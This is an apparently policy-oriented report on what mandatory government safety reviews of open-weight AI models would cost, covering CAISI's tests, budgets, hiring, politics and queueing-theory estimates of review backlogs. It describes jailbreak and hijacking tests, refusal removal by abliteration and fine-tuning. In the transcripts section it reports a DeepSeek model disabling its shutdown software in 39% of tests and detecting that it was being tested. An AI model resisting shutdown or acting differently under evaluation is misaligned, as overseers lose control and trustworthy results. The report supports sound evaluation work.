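Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so 29 attempts could use up to 2.9 billion. That would cost about $10,000 at V4 Pro's output price, but the actual cost would probably be much lower, because most tokens in such a task are text that the model rereads at a discounted price.

The computing still costs little compared with the staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year in total, or $6,700 a week. An engineer who spends a month improving the agent costs more than all the test runs described above.

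### Expert attacks and modified models

Attack testers try to jailbreak the model, which means using a trick prompt to get past its refusals, or to hijack it by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. CAISI has automated much of this work. It tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used a program to search for new attacks on that particular model. GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

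GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But on ExploitBench, where nothing in the task sounded malicious, it never refused to build working attacks.

Users of an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, either by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the pattern of activity that produces refusals. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed. It acknowledged that users could remove them and described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

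That omission probably mattered little for cyber skills, because the model attempted the attacks without any tricks, but it mattered more for biology. CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so the report can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a pathogen.

A mandatory review of open weights would require two more pieces of work. The evaluator would remove the model's refusals and rerun the tests for dangerous capabilities, which should take days, since the tools are public. It would also fine-tune the model to be better at something dangerous, because a criminal group or a foreign government could do the same. OpenAI did this kind of fine-tuning on its gpt-oss models before it released them in August 2025. It trained the models to be as capable as it could in biology and hacking,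 and found that they still fell short of o3, a closed model it already sold.

Fine-tuning has no natural stopping point. At $3 per chip per hour, a week on 64 chips would cost about $32,000, and two weeks on 256 chips about $258,000. A well-funded attacker could spend more than either. The law or the agency would have to specify the attacker's budget that evaluators should assume, or two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

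### Reading the transcripts

A score alone doesn't show why a model succeeded or failed. IFP points out that a model may have guessed the right answer or failed because the question was faulty, and that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of output to find out. At 15 minutes each, reading one transcript for every capture-the-flag and ExploitBench task would take about 80 hours, or two weeks of work for one person. Another model could read the transcripts first and flag unusual ones.

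Readers also look for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found many such signs when it ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017. In 39% of tests that warned the model of a shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down, but Fangcun cautioned that the model might behave differently in normal use. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* dates the work to 4–25 October. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October and gave Fangcun no special access, so the group had about nine days to test it and presumably spent the earlier days on older models.

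### What a laboratory trial adds

The most direct evidence on whether a model helps beginners do dangerous biology comes from an uplift trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

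The participants worked alone through tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI help succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small (P = 0.759). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

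So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

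The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost 34 weeks after the first session, and planning and recruitment took more time before that. Participants spent up to 23,900 hours on the trial, which would cost nearly $480,000 at an assumed $20 an hour, before any laboratory costs. By February the developers were selling newer models. A trial like this would take too long to run for each model under any release deadline now being discussed, so it makes more sense as an occasional check on whether quicker tests predict what people can do.

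### Writing the report, and running out of time

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 runs to 21 pages, with an appendix on settings and methods that would let another laboratory check the work. The report on Kimi K3 is a web page, which the institutes updated three weeks later. A report for a mandatory review would need more care than either, because it would also have to recommend something and a developer might challenge it. The findings also go out of date. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should reassess a model whenever its developer deploys an updated version.

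Outside evaluators mainly complain that they don't get enough time. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers who demand "razor-thin" turnaround times and limit what evaluators can learn about the model, which makes it hard to reach a confident conclusion. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators say that developers have most of the power. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but this won't help anyone test a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

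More time wouldn't solve every problem with testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about situations outside the test.

### Building tests and running them

The figures so far exclude the cost of building the tests, which may be the larger expense. IFP estimates that a well-funded CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million running evaluations and monitoring the field. Both figures cover more than testing, since the first includes standards for things like secure data centres and the second includes research on AI use abroad. Of the two, only running evaluations gets more expensive as more models arrive.

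A single test can take a long time to write. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, announced a partnership with CAISI in February 2025. The partnership's first benchmark, 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and specialists with doctorates reviewed, came out 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partners may not have worked on it the whole time. Once the benchmark was finished, Scale could run it on about 30 models.

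IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major changes, which would let CAISI move its engineers from building tests to running them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues instead that evaluators must keep writing harder questions as models improve, because a question is most informative when it is about as hard as the model can manage, and that fewer and fewer experts can write them. The paper assumes that costs rise ever more steeply, but this has not been measured directly.

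CAISI's record supports the pessimists, at least for cyber skills. Its 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking relied on the cyber benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench. By July 2026 it listed both as historical and had moved to harder ones. "The Last Ones" may be next, because the strongest closed models now complete it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

Automation has already removed most of the labour from running a test. CAISI uses Inspect, free software from UK AISI, which lets one institute run tests that another has written. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first shared guidance from a network of ten members, including the American and British institutes. This guidance should save some duplicated effort. The remaining work needs judgement, such as setting up an unfamiliar model, improving its tools and reading what it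 did.

Automation helps most with building tests when a computer can check the answers. A Security used a program that generates websites with planted flaws and confirms that the flaws are real, so it can produce tests that no model has seen. Laboratory biology has no equivalent, because a program can't tell whether a procedure would work in the lab.

### How many weeks per model?

The estimates below count the person-weeks needed to run existing tests on one model. They exclude laboratory trials and the work of building new tests. A team-week is five specialists working for one week.

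| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Automated tests | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Elicitation | 0.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Expert attacks | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Removing refusals and fine-tuning | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Reading transcripts | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Report | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total person-weeks** | **5** | **25** | **75** |
| **Team-weeks** | **1** | **5** | **15** |
| Staff cost | $34,000 | $170,000 | $500,000 |
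| Computing cost | $8,000 | $65,000 | $340,000 |

The low estimate assumes a model that standard software already supports, a ready-made agent, public jailbreaks and a brief review of the transcripts. It resembles CAISI's week with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The middle estimate adds a few weeks of work on prompts and tools, attacks designed for the model, a version with the refusals removed, and a week of fine-tuning on 64 chips. The high estimate assumes separate fine-tuning for cyber, biological and chemical skills, with two weeks on 256 chips, and outside experts in each field. The two servers that host the model run for one week in the low estimate, four in the middle and ten in the high.

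Staff costs are based on IFP's cost per employee, and the division of time between steps is a judgement that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The row for modified models is the least certain because it depends on how capable an attacker the evaluator assumes. The computing figures are much higher than IFP's budget would allow. IFP sets aside 8% of staff costs and overhead for computing, which would give the middle case about $15,000, less than a quarter of what it needs.

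The middle estimate is the most reasonable for a mandate, because the low one leaves out testing the modified model, which is the main reason to evaluate open weights before release. A single team would need about 35 days, slightly more than the 30 that Gottheimer's bill allows before an extension. A second team could shorten that, but not by half, because nobody can start fine-tuning or reading transcripts until the model is running.

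## What money and staff do government evaluators have?

CAISI gets about $10 million a year, enough for roughly 22 people. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, has six to eight times as much. Members of Congress have proposed giving CAISI $20 million or $100 million, but neither proposal has become law, and CAISI probably has less to spend in December 2026 than it had in the spring. A bigger budget would help, but CAISI also struggles to hire specialists on government salaries, and as of November it had no permanent director.

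### How public money reaches an evaluator

An American agency's budget starts with the president's request, which normally goes to Congress in February for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. Congress is not bound by the request, and it uses two kinds of law to fund programmes. An authorisation sets up a programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it, and an appropriation provides the money. Different committees write the two laws, so an agency can have an authorisation for $100 million and receive nothing. CAISI, by contrast, has received money every year without an authorisation.

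Congress also limits the total for its spending bills before anyone writes them. *Appropriations Watch* (2026), a tracker from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, describes how the Appropriations Committees divide that total among their subcommittees. The subcommittee that funds CAISI also funds the FBI, NASA and federal prosecutors, so extra money for testing AI models has to come from one of these or from the rest of the Commerce Department.

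CAISI's share is too small to appear in the headline figures. Congress gives one large sum to the research account of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and a statement accompanying the law says how NIST should divide it. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the fiscal 2026 statement told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million.

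That money also came late. The House passed the 2026 bill on 8 January and the Senate passed it a week later, three and a half months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking government shutdown. When Congress misses its deadline, it can avoid a shutdown by passing a continuing resolution, a stopgap that funds agencies for a few weeks or months, mostly at the previous year's rate. Agencies generally can't start new programmes under a stopgap, and managers who don't know the year's budget will hesitate to hire permanent staff.

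Officials can also find money without a new appropriation. IFP suggests several ways:

- NIST could shift money from its other work. IFP estimates that about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. The 2026 law makes this harder than it sounds, because NIST needs the committees' approval to take money from any programme that the statement lists.
- The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for computers or a burst of contract work, but it suits permanent salaries badly.
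- Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI. The Department of Homeland Security might pay for tests of a model that power companies use, for example.
- A bill called the EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects. If AI companies became the main donors, they would be paying for part of their own evaluator.

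IFP itself calls the smaller stopgaps, such as selling evaluations to other agencies, piecemeal and insufficient even for a minimal CAISI.

### What Congress has done about CAISI's budget in 2026

In May, IFP estimated that CAISI had about $15 million a year. Ten million came from the appropriation, and $5 million came from a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies replace old computer systems. IFP notes that the fund had approved it for a narrower purpose than the full range of CAISI's current work.

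The loan period ended on 30 September, and CAISI may have to repay some of the money. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), managers of the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) have required agencies to repay at least half of new investments since February 2024, and have favoured full repayment since May 2025. A second loan looks unlikely because Congress gave the whole fund $5 million for 2026, half of what CAISI borrowed, and both chambers propose the same amount for 2027.

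The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before the spring releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed a jump in cyberattack skills.

The same request would have more than doubled CAISI's budget while cutting the NIST research account that funds it by about $115 million, which gives NIST's other laboratories a reason to resist the increase. The House Appropriations Committee took up its version of the bill on 13 May. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) puts NIST's research programmes at $725 million in that version, which is $119 million below 2026 and $4 million below the request.

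Senate appropriators took until November to produce a draft bill, which totals $81.1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and other science agencies. CAISI's requested $27 million would be about 0.03% of the bill, so a shortage of federal money can't explain the delay. By mid-November the committee had not announced when or whether it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

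Since 1 October the government has run on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. The stopgap keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). CAISI's funding is probably also held largely at its 2026 level. At $10 million a year, CAISI would receive about $2 million for those ten weeks, compared with about $5.3 million at the rate the White House requested.

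On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, less than the White House had requested.

Obernolte thinks that is too little. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July, Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more but didn't name a figure.

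The $100 million figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan that preceded their FRONTIER Act. The draft would authorise that amount each year from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI collect fees from large AI developers and from the private organisations it licenses, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Not all of the money would pay for testing, because CAISI would also have to license and supervise the independent verification organisations, write guidelines and support tools for detecting AI-generated content. The draft would only authorise the funding, so appropriators could still give CAISI $10 million.

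### What would $26 million or $84 million buy?

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. The "limited" version would need $26 million a year and would run core tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as hidden backdoors and help with weapons or cyberattacks. It would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies and would meet with outside experts only twice a year. The White House's $27 million request is about enough to pay for this version.

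The "equipped" version needs $84 million. It would run many more tests, and run them more often, study how other countries use AI, and help set up a centre where banks and utilities could report AI-enabled attacks.

Both estimates rest on a cost of about $350,000 for each employee. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. NIST's own accounts show a ratio of 1.78. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that subtotal another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Working backwards gives the number of people a budget would support:

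people ≈ budget ÷ (1.10 × 1.18 × $350,000) ≈ budget ÷ $454,000

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | People |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 and each of the two years before | 22 |
| $15 million | The same with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited version | 57 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
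| $84 million | IFP's equipped version | 185 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 220 |

These are estimates of how many people the money would pay for, and CAISI's actual headcount may differ. They cover all staff, including managers and people who write standards. In the equipped version, the $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field would pay for about 39 people, some of whom would study foreign AI use instead of testing models.

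The model has some weak points, several of which IFP admits. It uses the same $350,000 for everybody, which is too much for an administrator and too little for a senior engineer. The second error matters more because CAISI needs senior engineers most. If CAISI paid salaries of $400,000 and the 1.8 multiplier still applied, $84 million would support about 90 people instead of 185. That calculation is pessimistic, since overhead such as office space doesn't rise with salary, but it shows how much the number of staff depends on pay.

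The model also assumes that other departments will help build the chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and that the tests will last for years. If either assumption is wrong, CAISI will need more people. The computing allowance, which is too small for a full review of one open-weight model, is about $5.7 million in the equipped version and under $700,000 at CAISI's present budget.

IFP presents its $84 million as similar to what peer organisations spend, but it used UK AISI's staffing to check its estimates, so the similarity isn't independent evidence. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

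IFP estimated the cost of the tasks in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, under which CAISI chooses what to test. It did not estimate the cost of a legal duty to review every covered model before release, which would add deadlines, secure storage for unreleased weights, formal decisions and probably lawsuits. The $84 million is therefore better read as the cost of a capable voluntary evaluator than of a mandate.

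### Evaluators in Britain, Europe and New York

Two press accounts imply similar budgets for UK AISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which implies almost $90 million if Transformer counted the loan.

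Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. It therefore has up to twice as much money per employee, which could pay for computing and outside researchers. Both governments set up their institutes in 2023, so age doesn't explain the gap.

UK AISI also seems to get more visible results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers decide what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. CAISI does have a respectable record of published assessments of open-weight models.

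The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because testing is only part of its job. In May 2024 the European Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. They also have to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, write guidance and support European AI research. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many staff could evaluate a new model from Mistral or Alibaba.

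New York's programme at Binghamton University has over 80 scientists, more people than CAISI would have on staff under the White House's requested budget. But university scientists usually also teach and do their own research, so they may amount to far fewer full-time evaluators.

None of these bodies has had to review every important model by a deadline. Even Britain's institute, the best funded of them, chooses which models to study and needs developers' agreement to see them early.

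### Why CAISI finds it hard to hire

Most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which was capped at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. The leading AI laboratories advertise research engineering jobs at well over $300,000, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that the government finds it hard to recruit in general, and harder to recruit testing experts, who could easily earn more in the private sector.

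CAISI can pay somewhat above the ordinary scale. IFP points to special categories for senior scientists and to jobs outside the normal hiring system. Federal law also limits pay in the senior scientist categories, to at most $225,700 in 2025, about 16% above the ordinary ceiling of $195,200. The draft Great American AI Act would go further by letting CAISI set pay above the General Schedule for critical technical experts. That may matter more than some of the extra funding, since an agency with $100 million and a $195,200 ceiling would still be competing for the small group of people willing to take a large pay cut.

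Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. Transformer reports that many people regard CAISI's small team as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Government can attract a few dozen excellent people by offering early access to unreleased models, classified information about real threats and a chance to influence policy, but these benefits may not attract 200.

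Hiring is also slow. Filling a federal job takes roughly three months on average, and a Top Secret clearance often takes more than six months after that. Evaluators can download GLM-5.2 and run public benchmarks on it without a clearance, but the most sensitive biological and nuclear tests use classified information, as does the process for measuring cyber skills that President Trump's June order created under the NSA.

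Kratsios wants skilled people to come for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry or a university. This makes the pay cut easier to accept, but someone who comes for two years and waits eight months for a clearance has only 16 months left for classified work, and CAISI then has to start again with a replacement. Many of these people would also go back to companies whose models they had tested, so CAISI would need rules on what they may work on and what they may take with them.

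Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or state government can lend an employee to a federal agency, and other federal departments can lend their own staff without charging for them. The lender can also take them back. The draft Great American AI Act would limit the work of contractors, consultants and temporary fellows from outside the government. Before one of them did AI work for an agency, both that person and the head of the agency would have to certify that the person would not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that commit the government. A visiting researcher could probably test a model and write up the results, but a permanent official would have to decide whether the developer may release it, so permanent officials would be the bottleneck.

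### Would more money fix the problem?

More money would fix part of the problem. On a $10 million budget, CAISI can't hire many more people even if they apply, and it can't rent much computing power. A $27 million budget would allow nearly three times the staff. The British example suggests that a government can usefully spend about $80 million on this work, and IFP thinks research on backdoors and resistance to attack could use a good deal more.

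An agency growing from about 22 people to 185 has to hire more than 160 specialists, and its few experienced evaluators have to interview and train them while still testing models. If Congress imposed a mandate and approved a large budget on the same day, reviews would be due well before the staff were ready. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act draft seems about right for a first round of hiring.

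Higher appropriations also wouldn't give CAISI any authority. No developer has to hand over a model, and no official has to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision in June to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what it could do, but the decision came out of a contest for influence between White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI was also only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. A mandate would give CAISI a formal role, but would not by itself make a president's advisers take its findings into account.

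Published open weights are a partial exception, because with more money CAISI can run more tests on them. To test models before publication, it also needs legal authority.

### How exposed is CAISI to politics?

An agency that depends on yearly appropriations and has no law establishing it is easy to redirect, and CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. As of November, the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

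Burns's removal also makes recruitment harder. The people best qualified to test frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that make them, and an administration may favour or disfavour any of those companies.

In May the Commerce Department took down an announcement that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. Some officials saw the order as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. Others complained that it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power, while White House advisers including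 David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the industry.

The ban on publishing was partial, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Both models are Chinese and open-weight, so officials may have been willing to let CAISI criticise foreign products while keeping its findings on American ones private. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

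In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its two sources, both former officials, spoke anonymously, so the details could be wrong, but the account is consistent with the October report.

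Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Under a mandate, a president could also push the agency to approve a friendly company's model or block a rival's. If the agency wrongly approved an open-weight model, outside researchers could download it and expose the mistake, though too late to undo it. They couldn't check a decision to block a model, because its weights would stay private.

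Moving CAISI closer to the White House may bring it more influence and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. This argument is reasonable, given how little CAISI's tests counted in June. An evaluator can also be close to political leaders and still publish, as UK AISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency.

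Kratsios and Cairncross would supervise CAISI's officials. Kratsios has told Congress that CAISI needs more resources, though in January he wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Cairncross, however, is among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI could easily end up with a larger budget and less freedom to report what it finds.

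Obernolte's main argument for writing CAISI into law is that it would keep each new administration from building its own agency from scratch. A law would make CAISI harder to abolish but not necessarily more independent, since the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director under the Great American AI Act draft. Protecting its independence better would require a fixed term for the director, limits on the grounds for dismissal, and a duty to publish results after a set period, with exceptions for dangerous details. Congress could add all of these at almost no cost.

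The president's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027, will be the first real test of whether closeness brings money. IFP wants the request to include the full $84 million, but a Congress under Democratic control will decide how much CAISI gets.

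## Would reviews pile up?

Reviews would pile up if evaluators had only just enough teams to do the work, but one or two extra teams would usually prevent it. If each review took one team five weeks, the past year's 19 open-weight releases would need 95 team-weeks. Two teams could supply that with five team-weeks to spare, but the average model would eventually wait about 46 weeks for its review to start. With a third team, the average wait would be less than two weeks.

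These figures come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. American drug reviewers, European device assessors and China's internet regulator have all had to handle large numbers of submissions, and their records include factors that the formulas leave out.

### Why a queue forms before capacity runs out

If one team needs four weeks for each review and developers submit a model exactly every five weeks, the team is busy 80% of the time and no model waits.

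Now suppose developers submit the same number of models but at random times. Three might arrive in one fortnight and none in the next two months. The team can't use its idle weeks to clear a later rush, so the average wait rises to eight weeks. If reviews also vary in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones, the average wait rises to 16 weeks, even though the team is still idle one week in five.

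Three quantities determine the wait:

- The arrival rate, λ, is the number of models that developers submit in a year.
- The review rate, μ, is the number of reviews one team could finish in a year if it were never idle.
- Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the teams' working capacity that incoming reviews take up. With c teams, ρ = λ ÷ (c × μ).

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the standard formula for several servers in 1917, to help telephone companies decide how many operators they needed. It assumes that submissions arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and very long ones are rare. The formula, now called Erlang C, gives the probability C that a new submission finds every team busy. Writing a for λ ÷ μ, the number of teams that the work would keep fully occupied:

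S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

X = (aᶜ/c!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

C = X ÷ (S + X)

mean wait = C ÷ (cμ − λ)

The bottom of the last fraction is the spare capacity, in reviews per year. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

Little's law, named after the American researcher John Little, then gives the backlog, meaning the models on which no evaluator has started work:

backlog = arrival rate × mean wait

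Little's law doesn't depend on Erlang's assumptions. It holds for any pattern of arrivals, provided the queue isn't growing indefinitely.

### An illustrative example with 60 models a year

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. Developers submit 60 models a year, and one team takes an average of four weeks to review each model. A team that works 50 weeks a year can finish 12.5 reviews, so the work would keep 60 ÷ 12.5 = 4.8 teams fully occupied.

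With five teams, utilisation is 4.8 ÷ 5 = 96%. S is 57.9 and X is 530.8, so C, the probability that a model has to wait, is 530.8 ÷ 588.7, or 0.90. The five teams can finish 62.5 reviews a year, 2.5 more than the 60 submitted. The mean wait is therefore 0.90 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36 years, or about 19 weeks, and the backlog is 60 × 0.36, or about 22 models.

| Teams | Utilisation | Mean wait | Models waiting | Share waiting more than 30 days |
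|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 18 weeks | 22 | 73% |
| 6 | 80% | 1.7 weeks | 2 | 14% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.5 weeks | 0.6 | 3% |

Adding a sixth team would increase staff by 20% and cut the wait by 90%. But each team would then be idle for 20% of the year on average, which a budget office could easily mistake for waste.

Small changes in the workload matter just as much. If submissions rise by 30%, to 78 a year, six teams can finish only 75 and the queue grows without limit. A seventh team would bring the average wait back to under four weeks. Longer reviews have the same effect. If each review took five weeks instead of four, reviewing 60 models a year would take up all of six teams' time.

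The table gives long-run averages, and an office that is almost fully busy takes many years to reach them. If the five teams started with no queue, they would have fewer than ten models waiting, on average, at the end of their first year. An official who saw only that year's results might decide that five teams were enough.

### What the example leaves out

Real launches bunch together more than the formula assumes, because developers respond to rivals and often publish several models at once. DeepSeek and Mistral released models a day apart in December 2025. Between late July and 13 August 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meta published four open-weight releases in under three weeks, when the year's average was one every 19 days. The formula already allows for bunching that happens by chance. But if the 60 models in the example arrived in 20 groups of three, the average wait with six teams would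 be 4.4 weeks instead of 1.7.

The formula treats teams as interchangeable, but an office might have only a few people who can judge biological risk or are cleared for classified tests. Suppose the six teams share two biologists, and each model needs a week and a half of one biologist's time. The biologists would be busy 90% of the time, and models would wait an average of 6.4 weeks for them, even if the office hired more software engineers.

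A developer might fix a problem and resubmit the model, or update it enough to need a new review. If one review in five leads to another full review, 60 submissions turn into 75 reviews, the most that six teams can do. A shorter second review would reduce the added work.

Assuming that review lengths are exponentially distributed overstates the waits if most reviews take about the same time. If every review took exactly four weeks, the waits in the table would fall by roughly half. But open-weight models differ a lot in how much work they need, and the estimates for one model range from one team-week to 15, with five in the middle. An exponential distribution with a mean of five weeks puts 18% of reviews below one week and 5% above 15, so it is a reasonable guess until real data exist. A strict deadline would cut the longest reviews short.

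### The same calculation with real release counts

The next table repeats the calculation using the number of releases in the twelve months to November 2026 and the low, middle and high estimates of work per model. The third column gives the smallest number of teams that could keep up on average.

| Reviews a year | Team-weeks each | Teams needed | Utilisation | Mean wait | Mean wait with one more team |
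|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (American and European developers only) | 5 | 1 | 60% | 7.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| 19 (all releases in the count) | 1 | 1 | 38% | 0.6 weeks | under 0.1 weeks |
| 19 | 5 | 2 | 95% | 46 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 19 | 15 | 6 | 95% | 43 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 27 (each model separately) | 5 | 3 | 90% | 14 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 38 (19 plus as many closed models) | 5 | 4 | 95% | 22 weeks | 2 weeks |

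The 38 in the last row is an assumption, made because a mandate would also cover closed models, which the same staff would have to test. A capability threshold that covered three to seven models a year would give results close to those in the first row.

CAISI's budget supports about 22 people. If half of them did nothing but test models, they would form two teams of five, which would barely be enough for 19 open-weight reviews of middling depth and would leave no time for closed models. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That is about 16 a year over the roughly two and a half years since the institute began. Many were probably much lighter than a mandate would require, so they don't show that CAISI could already handle mandatory reviews.

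With the Institute for Progress's $84 million "equipped" budget, CAISI would have at most seven such teams, which would be more than enough for any row with five team-weeks. If every review took 15 weeks, models would wait an average of six weeks, even if the teams reviewed only open-weight models.

Larger offices also have shorter waits at the same utilisation. At 95%, the average wait is 46 weeks with two teams and 22 weeks with four, because four teams are less likely to all be busy with long reviews at once. This is a reason to keep testing in one place instead of dividing it among several small agencies or private assessors.

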